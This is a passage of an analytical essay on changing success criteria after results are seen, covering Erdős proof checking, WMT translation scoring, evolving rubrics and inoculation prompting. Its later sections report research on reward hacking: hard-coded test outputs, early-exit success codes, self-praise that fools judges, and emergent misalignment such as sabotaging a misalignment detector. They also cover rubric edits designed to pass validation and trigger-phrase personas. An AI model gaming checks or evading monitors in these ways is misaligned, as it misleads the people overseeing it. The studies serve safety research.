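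A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so it can still succeed if Erdős guessed wrong. A program called Comparator then checks the model's theorem against the stored statement and rejects it unless the two are identical. Comparator also rejects a proof that changes a definition the statement depends on. Otherwise, a model could make a conjecture about prime numbers trivial by redefining "prime".

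Bloom still had to judge what Erdős wanted, and another mathematician might choose differently. But he chose before he knew which version a model would solve, so he could not have adjusted his choice to fit the result. He prefers the hardest version, which makes trivial solutions less likely but may sometimes be harder than what Erdős intended. If Bloom overlooked a loophole, a model that found it would still pass, and he would face the same decision as with Problem 124.

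In the first test, with a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures and four other models settled none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved the conjecture in Problem 1, which Erdős had described as "perhaps my first serious problem", but Adamczewski and Bloom left this out of the model's score because it cost $405. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had settled a total of 17 of the conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

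## Contests that changed how they scored entries

Nobody can list every good translation of a sentence, so a translation contest can't settle its right answers in advance the way Thomas Bloom could settle the wording of each Erdős conjecture. WMT, a yearly meeting of translation researchers that began in 2006, runs the best-known contest of this kind. Entrants translate the same set of new texts, and people rate the results. WMT also runs a contest for metrics, which are programs that score translations automatically. The winner is the metric whose scores agree best with the human ratings.

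Both contests have changed their scoring several times, usually because translation systems had improved. Some changes gave credit to good translations that had scored poorly under the old rules, while others made it harder for machines to appear equal to human translators. The researchers involved don't call either kind of change retroactive ratification.

### How BLEU scores a sentence

For most of WMT's history the standard metric was BLEU, which a team at IBM published in 2002 as a cheap stand-in for human judgment. It compares a machine's translation with a reference, meaning a translation by a person, in four steps:

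1. List every run of one, two, three and four words in the machine's translation.
2. For each length *n*, find *p*ₙ, the share of those runs that also occur in the reference.
3. Take the geometric mean of the four shares, (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4).
4. If the translation has *c* words and the reference has more, *r*, multiply the result by e^(1 − *r*/*c*). Otherwise a system could score well by offering only a few safe words.

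Suppose the reference is "The storm forced the airport to close on Monday", and two systems offer the translations below.

| Runs also in the reference | "The storm forced the airport to open on Monday" | "On Monday the airport had to shut because of the storm" |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 8 of 9 | 7 of 11 |
| Two words | 6 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| Three words | 4 of 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Four words | 3 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
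| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |

The first translation scores 0.66 even though it gets the main fact backwards, while the correct second translation scores zero. In practice researchers add up the counts over a whole test set, so one sentence can't reduce the score to zero, but a system that often words things differently from the reference still loses marks. This mattered little while machine translations were poor, because a translation that shared few words with the reference was usually wrong.

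### Why WMT stopped using it

BLEU kept its reputation partly because of how WMT tested metrics. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) notes that in the 2019 contest, leading metrics had correlations with human ratings as high as 0.9 across all the translation systems, but some of the correlations were negative among the four best systems. A metric can have a high correlation because it separates very bad systems from decent ones, but that doesn't help anyone choose between two good ones.

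*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) provided more direct evidence. The researchers had a translation model produce many candidates for each sentence, then used BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, to pick the candidate that agreed best with the others. Nine professional translators judged the German and English results, and the candidates picked with BLEURT did better than the model's usual output, even though their BLEU scores were lower.

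By 2024 the organisers were leaving BLEU out of their automatic ranking "on purpose", according to *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024). They also left out chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, and explained that such metrics had matched human ratings poorly for years.

Dropping BLEU was retroactive ratification, since researchers changed the measure after seeing good translations that it undervalued. It was also a correction, because BLEU was only a proxy for human judgments of a translation, and WMT had been collecting those judgments all along. The organisers could therefore check the change against something other than the new systems' output. That check is only as reliable as the raters, and in 2018 a dispute broke out over their reliability.

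### The human-parity claim

Hassan, Aue and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that Microsoft's system had reached "human parity" on news articles from WMT's 2017 test. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference in human ratings between the system's translations and a professional's. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time.

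Two groups re-examined the claim within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with a human translation, either as isolated sentences or as whole articles. They collected about 200 comparisons for each condition.

| Which version was better? | Machine | Tie | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
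| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

On accuracy, the machine's small lead on single sentences could be due to chance, but the human lead on whole articles was statistically significant. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same company three different names in one article. Each name can look fine on its own, so only a rater who sees the whole article will catch the mistake.

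Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the contest. Such sentences tend to be simpler, and are easier to translate back into English. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. In the group's comparison, professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human translations from a machine's.

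Microsoft could fairly have complained that the standard changed after its system had met it. Rating single sentences was normal practice at the time, and few people had objected while machines were losing. The timing does suggest a bias, because a model's success prompted the scrutiny. Benchmark audits that recheck only a model's failures have the opposite bias. But the new conditions made sense, because people read news as articles, and a contest in translating from Chinese should use texts originally written in Chinese. Läubli's raters also judged the same system with and without the extra context, so his comparison shows what difference it made. The earlier result was a false pass, at least if "parity" means that a reader would find the machine's article as good as the translator's.

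*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) revisited three language pairs from the 2019 WMT contest in which machines had apparently equalled or beaten human translators. When better-qualified raters judged the translations with more context, only the claim of parity from English into German held up.

The stricter conditions then became the rule for everyone. The 2025 contest used only texts originally written in the source language and showed raters each passage in its surrounding document.

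### Marking errors instead of giving scores

Crowd workers had been giving each translation an overall score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark individual errors instead, in more than 100,000 segments from the 2020 contest, translated from English into German or from Chinese into English. The method, called MQM, gives a major error five points, a minor error one point and a minor punctuation error a tenth of a point, and the lowest total wins. In the airport example, "open" for "close" would add five points, however smoothly the sentence reads.

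The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd and, unlike the crowd, put human translations clearly ahead of every machine. The order in the metrics' contest also changed completely when the professionals' marks served as the standard. Google's researchers found that some metrics based on language models agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

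The change in scoring restored a standard that the contest's procedure had let slip. The cause was not the kind of criteria drift found in single graders, and nobody showed that crowd workers had grown more lenient. More likely, the procedure stopped working, though nobody had changed it, because the systems had improved until a quick overall score could no longer detect the remaining differences.

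Machines stood to gain more from the end of BLEU, and human translators from expert marking, but both reforms brought the scoring closer to what a competent bilingual reader would conclude from the original and the translation. The reformers' case is strengthened by the fact that expert marking was expensive and its results were unfavorable to the machines, including those of the company that paid for the study.

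### Metrics learned from ratings

The metrics that replaced BLEU are neural networks trained on human ratings from earlier years. They learn to predict the score a person would give, based on the original sentence, the machine's translation and usually a reference translation. "Shut" can earn the same credit as "close" because raters have often accepted such substitutions.

A learned metric reflects the preferences in its training data and those built into the contest that selects it. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that WMT's method of comparing metrics favors adequacy (keeping the meaning) over fluency (reading well). Metrics that also favor adequacy rank higher, so developers have a reason to build more of them. Many readers would want that priority, but WMT never openly chose it.

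Developers can also train their systems to score well on a learned metric, which caused problems even before the current generation of AI. *Removing Biases from Trainable MT Metrics by Using Self-Training* (2015) reports that when researchers tuned a system to BEER, an early learned metric, its translations were about 15% longer than the references. BEER rewarded translations for including as many of the reference's words as possible and penalised extra words only slightly. After the researchers corrected this bias, the lengths matched the references almost exactly. In that year's contest for tuning methods, human judges preferred the corrected version to every other submission, though not to the organisers' baseline, which used BLEU.

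That change corrected the specification in response to reward hacking. The correction was easy because anyone can count words, but faults in modern learned metrics are harder to see.

### The favourite of the automatic ranking

In 2025 WMT received 36 entries and added 24 language models and online services for comparison. People could not rate them all in every language, so the organisers first ranked them automatically by averaging five scores, three from learned metrics and two from language models acting as judges. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues published this ranking in August 2025 in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, and warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. They said human ratings would supersede the automatic ranking.

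Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in every language pair but one. Its developers had trained it with two reward signals: a larger version of one of the contest's three learned metrics, and a language-model judge that used the same method as the contest's two judges. These signals were therefore closely related to three of the contest's five scores.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report the human results in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Of the 16 language pairs that people rated, Tencent's system tied for first in two, Korean and Italian. The table gives average human scores out of 100 for five of the pairs in which the system had led the automatic ranking. The numbers in brackets are rankings, shown as a range where the ratings could not separate systems.

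| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 (1–4) | 79.4 (1–4) | none |
| Chinese | 88.2 (2–4) | 83.8 (6–11) | 82.1 (11–13) |
| Estonian | 70.3 (5–6) | 78.8 (2) | 83.1 (1) |
| Japanese | 79.9 (8–12) | 85.8 (2–4) | 89.2 (1) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 (11–16) | 60.6 (4) | 78.5 (1) |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on metrics may explain the gap. They note that other systems, at least some of which had also used metrics in training or to select their output, fell in the same way. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same system without the metrics. Tencent's system was still the best of the smaller, openly available systems in ten language pairs, though its metric scores greatly overstated how good it was.

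The Arabic result is the most extreme. The contest asked for Egyptian Arabic, the everyday spoken variety, but many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers and books. Metrics that can't tell the two apart would not penalise this, but the human raters gave such systems almost no credit. The organisers kept to the variety they had asked for. One could argue that this was too harsh, since educated Egyptians read the standard language easily and would expect it in a news article. Accepting that argument after seeing the results would have been retroactive ratification, and it would have been tempting because many of the strongest entries would have gained.

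The automatic ranking also decided which systems people would rate, usually about 18 for each language pair. The rest kept their automatic rank as their official result. Human raters could therefore demote an overrated system, but they could not promote one that had been wrongly excluded because of its metric scores. The Arabic results suggest that wrongful exclusion was a real risk. Command A, a language model from Cohere, came second among the machines in the human ratings, although at least 13 of them had placed above it in the automatic ranking. Another 19 systems received no human rating in Arabic.

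Cohere employs the contest's lead organiser and entered a version of its Command A model, which was also one of the two language-model judges. Cohere employees did the Italian ratings too. They don't seem to have favoured their employer, since they ranked its entry fifth to seventh, while the automatic ranking had put it second. But an organiser in this position has an interest in how the scoring works. Publishing both rankings side by side let outsiders check for themselves, much as METR publishes its time horizons under different treatments of cheating.

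### Human ratings for every entry

For 2026, WMT's organisers stopped using automatic scores to eliminate entries. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced the change in March, months before anyone submitted a translation, so no entrant could say that the rule had changed to suit a result. WMT also adopted a new rating method, described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which raters see several translations of the same text at once. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, point out that people entering metrics therefore could not know how the new ratings would differ from the old. This uncertainty is awkward for entrants, but it also makes the ratings harder to tune for.

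The 2026 metrics contest produced a surprise, which *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces from WMT's findings. Agreement with human ratings, averaged over eight language pairs and two ways of measuring it, was as follows (1 would be perfect):

| Metric | How it works | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language model as judge | 0.830 |
| chrF | Shared runs of characters | 0.746 |
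| COMET22 | Learned from ratings | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | BLEU applied to pieces of words | 0.725 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Learned from ratings | 0.681 |

The old counting methods, which WMT had dropped as misleading, beat xCOMET-XXL, the metric that Tencent had used to train its 2025 entry. This may be because so many developers now optimise for learned metrics that a high score means much less than it did, while hardly anyone optimises for chrF. The choice of languages or better references could also explain it. The best language-model judges did much better than either group, so these results don't justify going back to BLEU. However, a judge based on the older Llama 3.3 scored only 0.697.

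Entrants have already begun to use language models as judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces several translations of each passage and has language models vote on them in pairs. When people do the final scoring, this helps only to the extent that the models share human preferences. If a language model did the final scoring, entrants could again optimise their translations for the scorer before submitting them.

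A judge may also favour its own work. Tencent's new scoring method, TransRubric, averages the verdicts of two language models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On Tencent's general translation tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got the highest score when it reasoned before answering. It came fourth under a different method that used an OpenAI model as the judge. The gaps between the leaders are small, and the two methods differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence of favouritism. Under both methods, Tencent's own model led the systems that answer without reasoning first.

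### When the reference is no longer the best translation

BLEU and most learned metrics depend on the human reference being a good translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) checked this against WMT's expert error marks. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no reference ranked first in any of the three pairs, and the references placed second, sixth, eighth and ninth. Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

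Kim and colleagues also planted errors in references to test whether metrics would detect them. The hardest to detect was a changed name, such as Pablo Picasso in place of a lesser-known painter. With the wrong name in the reference, chrF gave the same machine translation a higher score 98% of the time, and even the best learned metric did so 23% of the time. Such errors reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems. A human translator's mistake can therefore make a system that gets a name right lose to one that gets it wrong.

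In 2025 the human reference shared or held first place in six of the 15 language pairs that had one. It won by almost ten points in Icelandic, but in Chinese ten machines scored higher. The organisers caution against concluding that machines had overtaken good translators, because WMT's references are professional work but don't get the repeated editing that a published novel or a sworn translation does, and because the results may partly reflect the raters' taste in style and vocabulary. Agreement between raters was also low for Chinese, with a correlation of 0.23 on the passages they all scored.

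Taste matters here because people now read a lot of machine translation and may come to hear its phrasing as normal. Nobody has shown that this has happened to WMT's raters, but one result for an automatic judge is suggestive. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that a judge working without reference translations ranked machine translations that people had corrected near the top, and translations that people had written from scratch in the middle. The judge's developers suggest that the corrected versions may simply be more polished, or that the judge may penalise the freer choices people make when translating from scratch, which would be a subtler form of BLEU's old fault.

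Human raters could be tested for the same preference. Translators who had never seen the machines' versions could compare the from-scratch translations with the original text alone and mark any errors. If they found few errors in translations that WMT's raters had ranked below the machines' versions, those raters were probably marking down unfamiliar phrasing.

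## Training methods that revise the objective from the model's behaviour

When WMT's organisers changed their scoring, they changed the ranking of the translation systems but not the systems themselves. Changing the scoring used in training alters the system, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores well. Two recent methods respond to the model's behaviour during training. With evolving rubrics, a language model keeps adding criteria based on the answers it reads. With inoculation prompting, developers leave a faulty reward in place and tell the model that exploiting it is allowed. The researchers don't call either method retroactive ratification, and the term fits each one differently.

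### Learning from a rubric

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A program can often check a calculation or a piece of code, but not a research report. For such work developers can use a rubric:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A judge, usually another language model, marks each answer on every criterion. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for things an answer should avoid.
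3. The answer's score is the weighted sum of its marks, divided by the total of the positive weights.
4. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Suppose the question is how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for saying that the gas turns limewater milky and 3 for explaining how to set up the test. An answer that earns only the limewater points scores 9/12, or 0.75. If someone adds a criterion that deducts 3 points for irrelevant detail, and the answer contains some, its score falls to 6/12, or 0.5. The model will learn to leave out such detail, although the question hasn't changed.

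*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses the limewater question to show what a fixed rubric misses. It also cites a case of reward hacking in which models learned to praise their own answers, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and often fooled the judge. Few people writing a rubric in advance would think to forbid such self-praise.

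### How a rubric evolves

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a small model to search the web and write reports with citations. For most training questions, the procedure was as follows:

1. Before training, a web search gathers documents on the question, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writes a starting rubric from them. These criteria stay in use throughout.
2. During training, the model researches the question and writes several reports.
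3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the searches behind them and the current rubric, then proposes new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric doesn't yet mention. Negative criteria penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.
4. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, marks the reports, and training favours those with higher scores.
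5. Software deletes any added criterion on which every report got the same mark. It ranks the rest by how much the marks varied and keeps a limited number from the top.

Rezaei and colleagues instead began with rubrics written by people, averaging 10 criteria for general questions and 18 for expert ones. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version, and turned the differences into about eight extra criteria. The researchers instructed it to separate helpful answers from those "gaming the system" and not to draw on its own knowledge, so every new criterion had to be based on one of the two answers it was comparing.

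That rule stops o3-mini from inventing requirements, but it also keeps any quality missing from both answers out of the rubric. The language models that Szymanski and colleagues studied had no such rule, but they also added no criteria for what the answers lacked.

Adding a positive criterion is retroactive ratification, because it counts something towards success only after the model has done it. It may also be a correction, if the overseer would have asked for the same thing had she thought of it. Adding a penalty for copying sources is different, because it counts against the output that prompted it.

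### What the new criteria add

The gains over fixed rubrics are real but modest. In *DR Tulu*, evolving rubrics added up to 2 points to the average benchmark score compared with the starting rubric alone, and the gap widened as training went on. The 15.6-point lead in the paper's abstract is over a rival open model, which Shao and colleagues had not trained. Rezaei and colleagues report larger gains on two tests of general helpfulness, in which a model's answers compete with those of another system:

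| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With added criteria, compared with the initial model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| With added criteria, compared with the previous step's model | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The added criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 points. But judges on that test tend to prefer longer answers, and the largest gain after adjustment for length was 3.5 points. The same adjustment eliminated the 16-point gain from the human-written rubrics.

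Both teams also tested their models without the new criteria, using rubrics that people had written or checked, and the models still improved. This is good evidence that the new criteria mostly captured things people wanted, not just the models' habits.

### Who approves a criterion

In both methods, a language model proposes each new criterion and no person approves it. The remaining filters remove duplicates or, in *DR Tulu*, criteria that give every report the same mark. A criterion that gives reports different marks may still measure a difference that doesn't matter.

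The limewater question shows what can go wrong. Rezaei and colleagues give "This reaction is specific to CO2" as an example of a desirable statement that the fixed rubric would not reward, but the statement is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. They offer it only as an illustration and do not report that o3-mini turned it into a criterion. A chemist reviewing the criteria would probably have noticed the mistake, but o3-mini had instructions not to rely on its own knowledge.

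Rezaei and colleagues justify their method with an inequality. They assume that the overseer's true standard is a fixed list of criteria, some of which the rubric leaves out. Let *g* be the direction in which training would move the model under the true standard, and *ĝ* the direction in which the rubric moves it. Then

‖*g* − *ĝ*‖ ≤ *C* × (total weight of the missing criteria),

where *C* depends on how sharply the model's answers respond to small changes in its settings. Each missing criterion that o3-mini finds lowers this limit on the error. The argument assumes, though, that every new criterion belongs on the true list. If o3-mini adds one that the overseer never wanted, with a weight of 3, the limit rises by 3*C*. So the inequality supports evolving rubrics only where someone has other grounds for thinking the new criteria are right.

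In one experiment, Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from. After 1,000 steps, the average score had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. This supports their claim that the method doesn't need a stronger model to supervise it. It also means that a copy of the untrained system was writing and applying the standard, using the system's own answers as material. Researchers studying "riggable" learning processes have formally analysed when a system can influence its own target in this way.

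### Edits that pass validation

Developers usually check a revised rubric by measuring how often a judge using it agrees with people on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, show that a rubric can pass this check and still change the judge's preferences elsewhere, which they call rubric-induced preference drift. Their judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, read pairs of answers and picked the better or the less harmful one. They validated each revised rubric on one set of pairs, then measured the judge's accuracy on a different target set.

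| Task | Original rubric | Refined on the benchmark only | Searched for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

The largest drop, 27.9 percentage points, left accuracy not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The same rubric had raised accuracy on the benchmark from 68.6% to 70.6%, but it came from a search designed to find harmful rewordings that would pass validation. A conference abstract on the finding, *When Rubrics Backfire*, gives the 27.9% figure without mentioning the search, so readers could think that routine editing does this much damage. Routine refinement, shown in the middle column, changed accuracy by at most 4.7 points, and one of the changes was an improvement.

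The drift was hard to detect by reading the rubrics. In blind comparisons, human and AI reviewers tended to prefer the altered rubrics to the originals. One altered rubric favoured short answers, and a model trained on the resulting judgements began to give one-word replies where a brief explanation would have been better. Another treated refusal as the safest course, and the trained model refused harmless requests. Validating on a second benchmark reduced the damage in three of the four tasks but did not reduce the 27.9-point drop.

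Although Ding and colleagues did not test evolving rubrics, their results matter here because *DR Tulu*'s rubrics change throughout training and nobody validates each change. Good final scores on four benchmarks make serious drift unlikely on similar questions, but don't rule it out on other kinds of questions.

### Permission to hack

Unlike evolving rubrics, which change the reward, inoculation prompting changes the instruction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain that instead of improving the oversight, "we modify our instructions to align with our oversight". In one experiment, they trained a model on code that passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected result. They added an instruction to each problem to write code that would pass the visible test but fail on almost anything else. When tested without this instruction, the model cheated less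 and solved more problems than a model trained on the same code without the instruction.

Another team independently published the same idea in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In its simplest example, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. If each training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when that sentence is removed. Because the instruction already leads the model to answer in Spanish, training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

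Anthropic applied the method to a more worrying problem in a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, published in November 2025. Earlier research had found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. Anthropic asked whether reward hacking could cause it too. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, who repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute, describe the design:

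1. The researchers gave a model knowledge of certain hacks, either by describing them in its prompt or by training it on invented documents about them. One hack ends the program early with a code that signals success.
2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks in which these hacks worked.
3. Once it had learned to hack, they tested it for misbehaviour on other tasks, such as disabling a monitor or framing a colleague.

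The model's misbehaviour spread beyond hacking. According to The Decoder, it built a deliberately weak version of a tool for detecting misalignment. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but as much as 70% of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. Anthropic then told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The hacking continued, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. The tests behind this figure did not include the permission. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique to train its Claude models.

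One explanation is that the instruction changes what the model learns from hacking. A model that is rewarded for a hack the developer has forbidden gets practice in disobedience, whereas the same hack is compliance if the developer has allowed it. MacDiarmid and colleagues proposed that the permission breaks a link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned from its original training text. In a discussion of the post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the Wichers project doubts that the effect comes from matching the instruction to the behaviour. On this view, the prompt makes the model inclined to behave even worse than the training examples, so the examples no longer push it in a bad direction. The prompt would then work whether or not it grants permission.

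### Later tests

Golechha and colleagues found that in open models, reward hacking appeared reliably but wider misalignment did not. They trained one model six times with different instructions, ranging from a plea to hack to an order not to. It learned to hack every time, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to. Inoculation brought no clear benefit. This is weak evidence against the method, because each instruction was run only once, and a similar model in the main experiment had averaged only 4.3% on the misalignment tests, so there was little misbehaviour to prevent.

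Other results are more favourable. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models were trained on arithmetic puzzles that they could solve by tampering with the test. They did so almost every time during training, but hardly ever once the researchers removed the inoculation prompt. A newer alternative, which trains the model on specially written documents at an earlier stage, has not displaced inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), it did worse than inoculation prompting on questions close to the risky advice used in training, and about as well on others.

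Some of the benefit may come from the presence of a fixed phrase in training rather than from the permission it gives. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a model can tie what it learns to any such phrase, so removing even an arbitrary one may suppress the behaviour. This can't explain all of the benefit, because Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, did much worse than instructions to cheat. The placebo prompts in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also did worse than real ones.

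The method can also be fragile. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced its later flattery. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, so suppressing flattery does not by itself teach the behaviour a developer would want.

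### A choice or a concession

The permission is arguably a deliberate choice by the overseer. The developer writes it before the model acts, so in any one training exercise it is advance authorisation, not ratification. The developer also decides which tasks it covers and withdraws it before release. The evaluations still count hacking as a failure throughout. In *Countdown-Code* the withdrawal worked almost perfectly, which suggests the developer had kept control over what the model did in use.

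But developers probably wouldn't give this permission if they could easily stop the hacking. Wichers and colleagues recommend the method for cases where better oversight is expensive or infeasible, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic tried it because blocking every hack is difficult. The UK experiment is a clearer example, because the model that was told not to hack learned to do so anyway, and permission means less when a prohibition would have had no effect.

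The breadth of the permission also matters. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, notes that fine-tuning on fixed examples needed prompts that named the exact misbehaviour, while general permission worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Unlike a prompt that names a known hack, general permission also covers hacks that nobody has discovered yet, so a developer who gives it takes the same kind of risk as the principal who approved the chandelier without inspecting it.

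On balance, by giving permission, the developer accepts the hack on the training tasks to keep control over the model's behaviour elsewhere. The reward already reinforced the hack, so the developer loses little by admitting it, and can still discard the faulty tasks or decide not to release the model. The main risk is that an easy workaround makes repairing the tests seem less urgent, although every false pass still rewards the model for something other than solving the problem.

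### Relabelling an act and adopting it

Allowing an act in one training exercise is different from making it a goal. Suppose the firm with the slow sales report trains its AI system on practice tasks that test only loading time. The manager knows the system can pass by estimating the figures, so she tells it that estimates are acceptable in these exercises. Her real reports must still be exact. If she later accepted estimates in the real reports because the system kept producing them, she would be changing her standard to match its behaviour.

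By this measure, evolving rubrics come closer to adoption than inoculation does, even though the behaviour they reward is usually harmless. Inoculation leaves the standard for real use unchanged, whereas a new positive criterion in an evolving rubric becomes part of what training rewards, and nobody tells the model before release that the criterion no longer applies.

Whether the relabelled behaviour stays confined to the training prompt depends on how the model generalises, and Dubiński and colleagues found that it can also appear under other prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". With no prompt the model seemed fine, but it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under innocuous prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, they added a few training examples that made the model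 answer as Adolf Hitler when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation brought this close to zero in most runs, but restoring the training prompt raised it to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

These experiments fine-tuned models on fixed examples. Anthropic's method may leak less, because in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers and usually reasons before giving them. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately, using models trained to give false answers to trivia questions. With the training prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1,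 including the reasoning cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But including only the empty reasoning markers also cut it, to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself may explain only a small part of the drop. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning.

Wichers and colleagues also found that, in two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when a user asked it to. They suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the phrase used in training as an accidental trigger, and tries to remove its effect by training the model to answer as usual when the phrase reappears.

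A developer who has used inoculation knows which phrase to test before release, whereas one who didn't notice misaligned examples in the training data doesn't know what to look for. But testing only the exact phrase is not enough, because opposite and barely related prompts can also trigger the unwanted behaviour.

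## Organisations that came to accept what they had got

A large organisation usually takes years to change what it counts as success, while a rubric can change between one training step and the next. The organisation also leaves behind memos, minutes and waivers, so outsiders can follow the change in detail. Sociologists developed the main ideas about such changes decades before anyone applied them to AI.

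### When a rule becomes the goal

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton described how people come to treat a rule as an end in itself when it began as a means. This is goal displacement, and Merton explained it in four steps:

1. A large office needs predictable staff, so it trains and rewards them for keeping to the rules.
2. The staff come to value the rules for their own sake and stop asking what they are for.
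3. A case arrives that the rules' authors did not foresee, and the staff apply the rules anyway.
4. The habits that make the office efficient in ordinary cases make it fail in this one.

Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials held that he had interrupted his by going to Antarctica, although he went with an American expedition. The rule was presumably meant to test whether an applicant had lasting ties to the country, and Balchen's trip was hardly evidence that he lacked them.

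Banton and Sills's encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations* gives other causes of goal displacement. The leaders of a union or charity may run it to keep their posts, and small groups of colleagues may set their own norms, such as working more slowly than managers want.

Balchen's officials followed the specification but lost sight of its intent, whereas in retroactive ratification people change the specification. An organisation can do both if its staff follow every procedure while the standard behind the procedures changes. According to one influential account, this happened with the seals on the Space Shuttle's boosters.

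### Seals that hot gas should never have touched

Crews assembled the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters at the launch site by stacking steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep heat away from both. A similar joint connected the nozzle. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986) that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas even to touch the rings.

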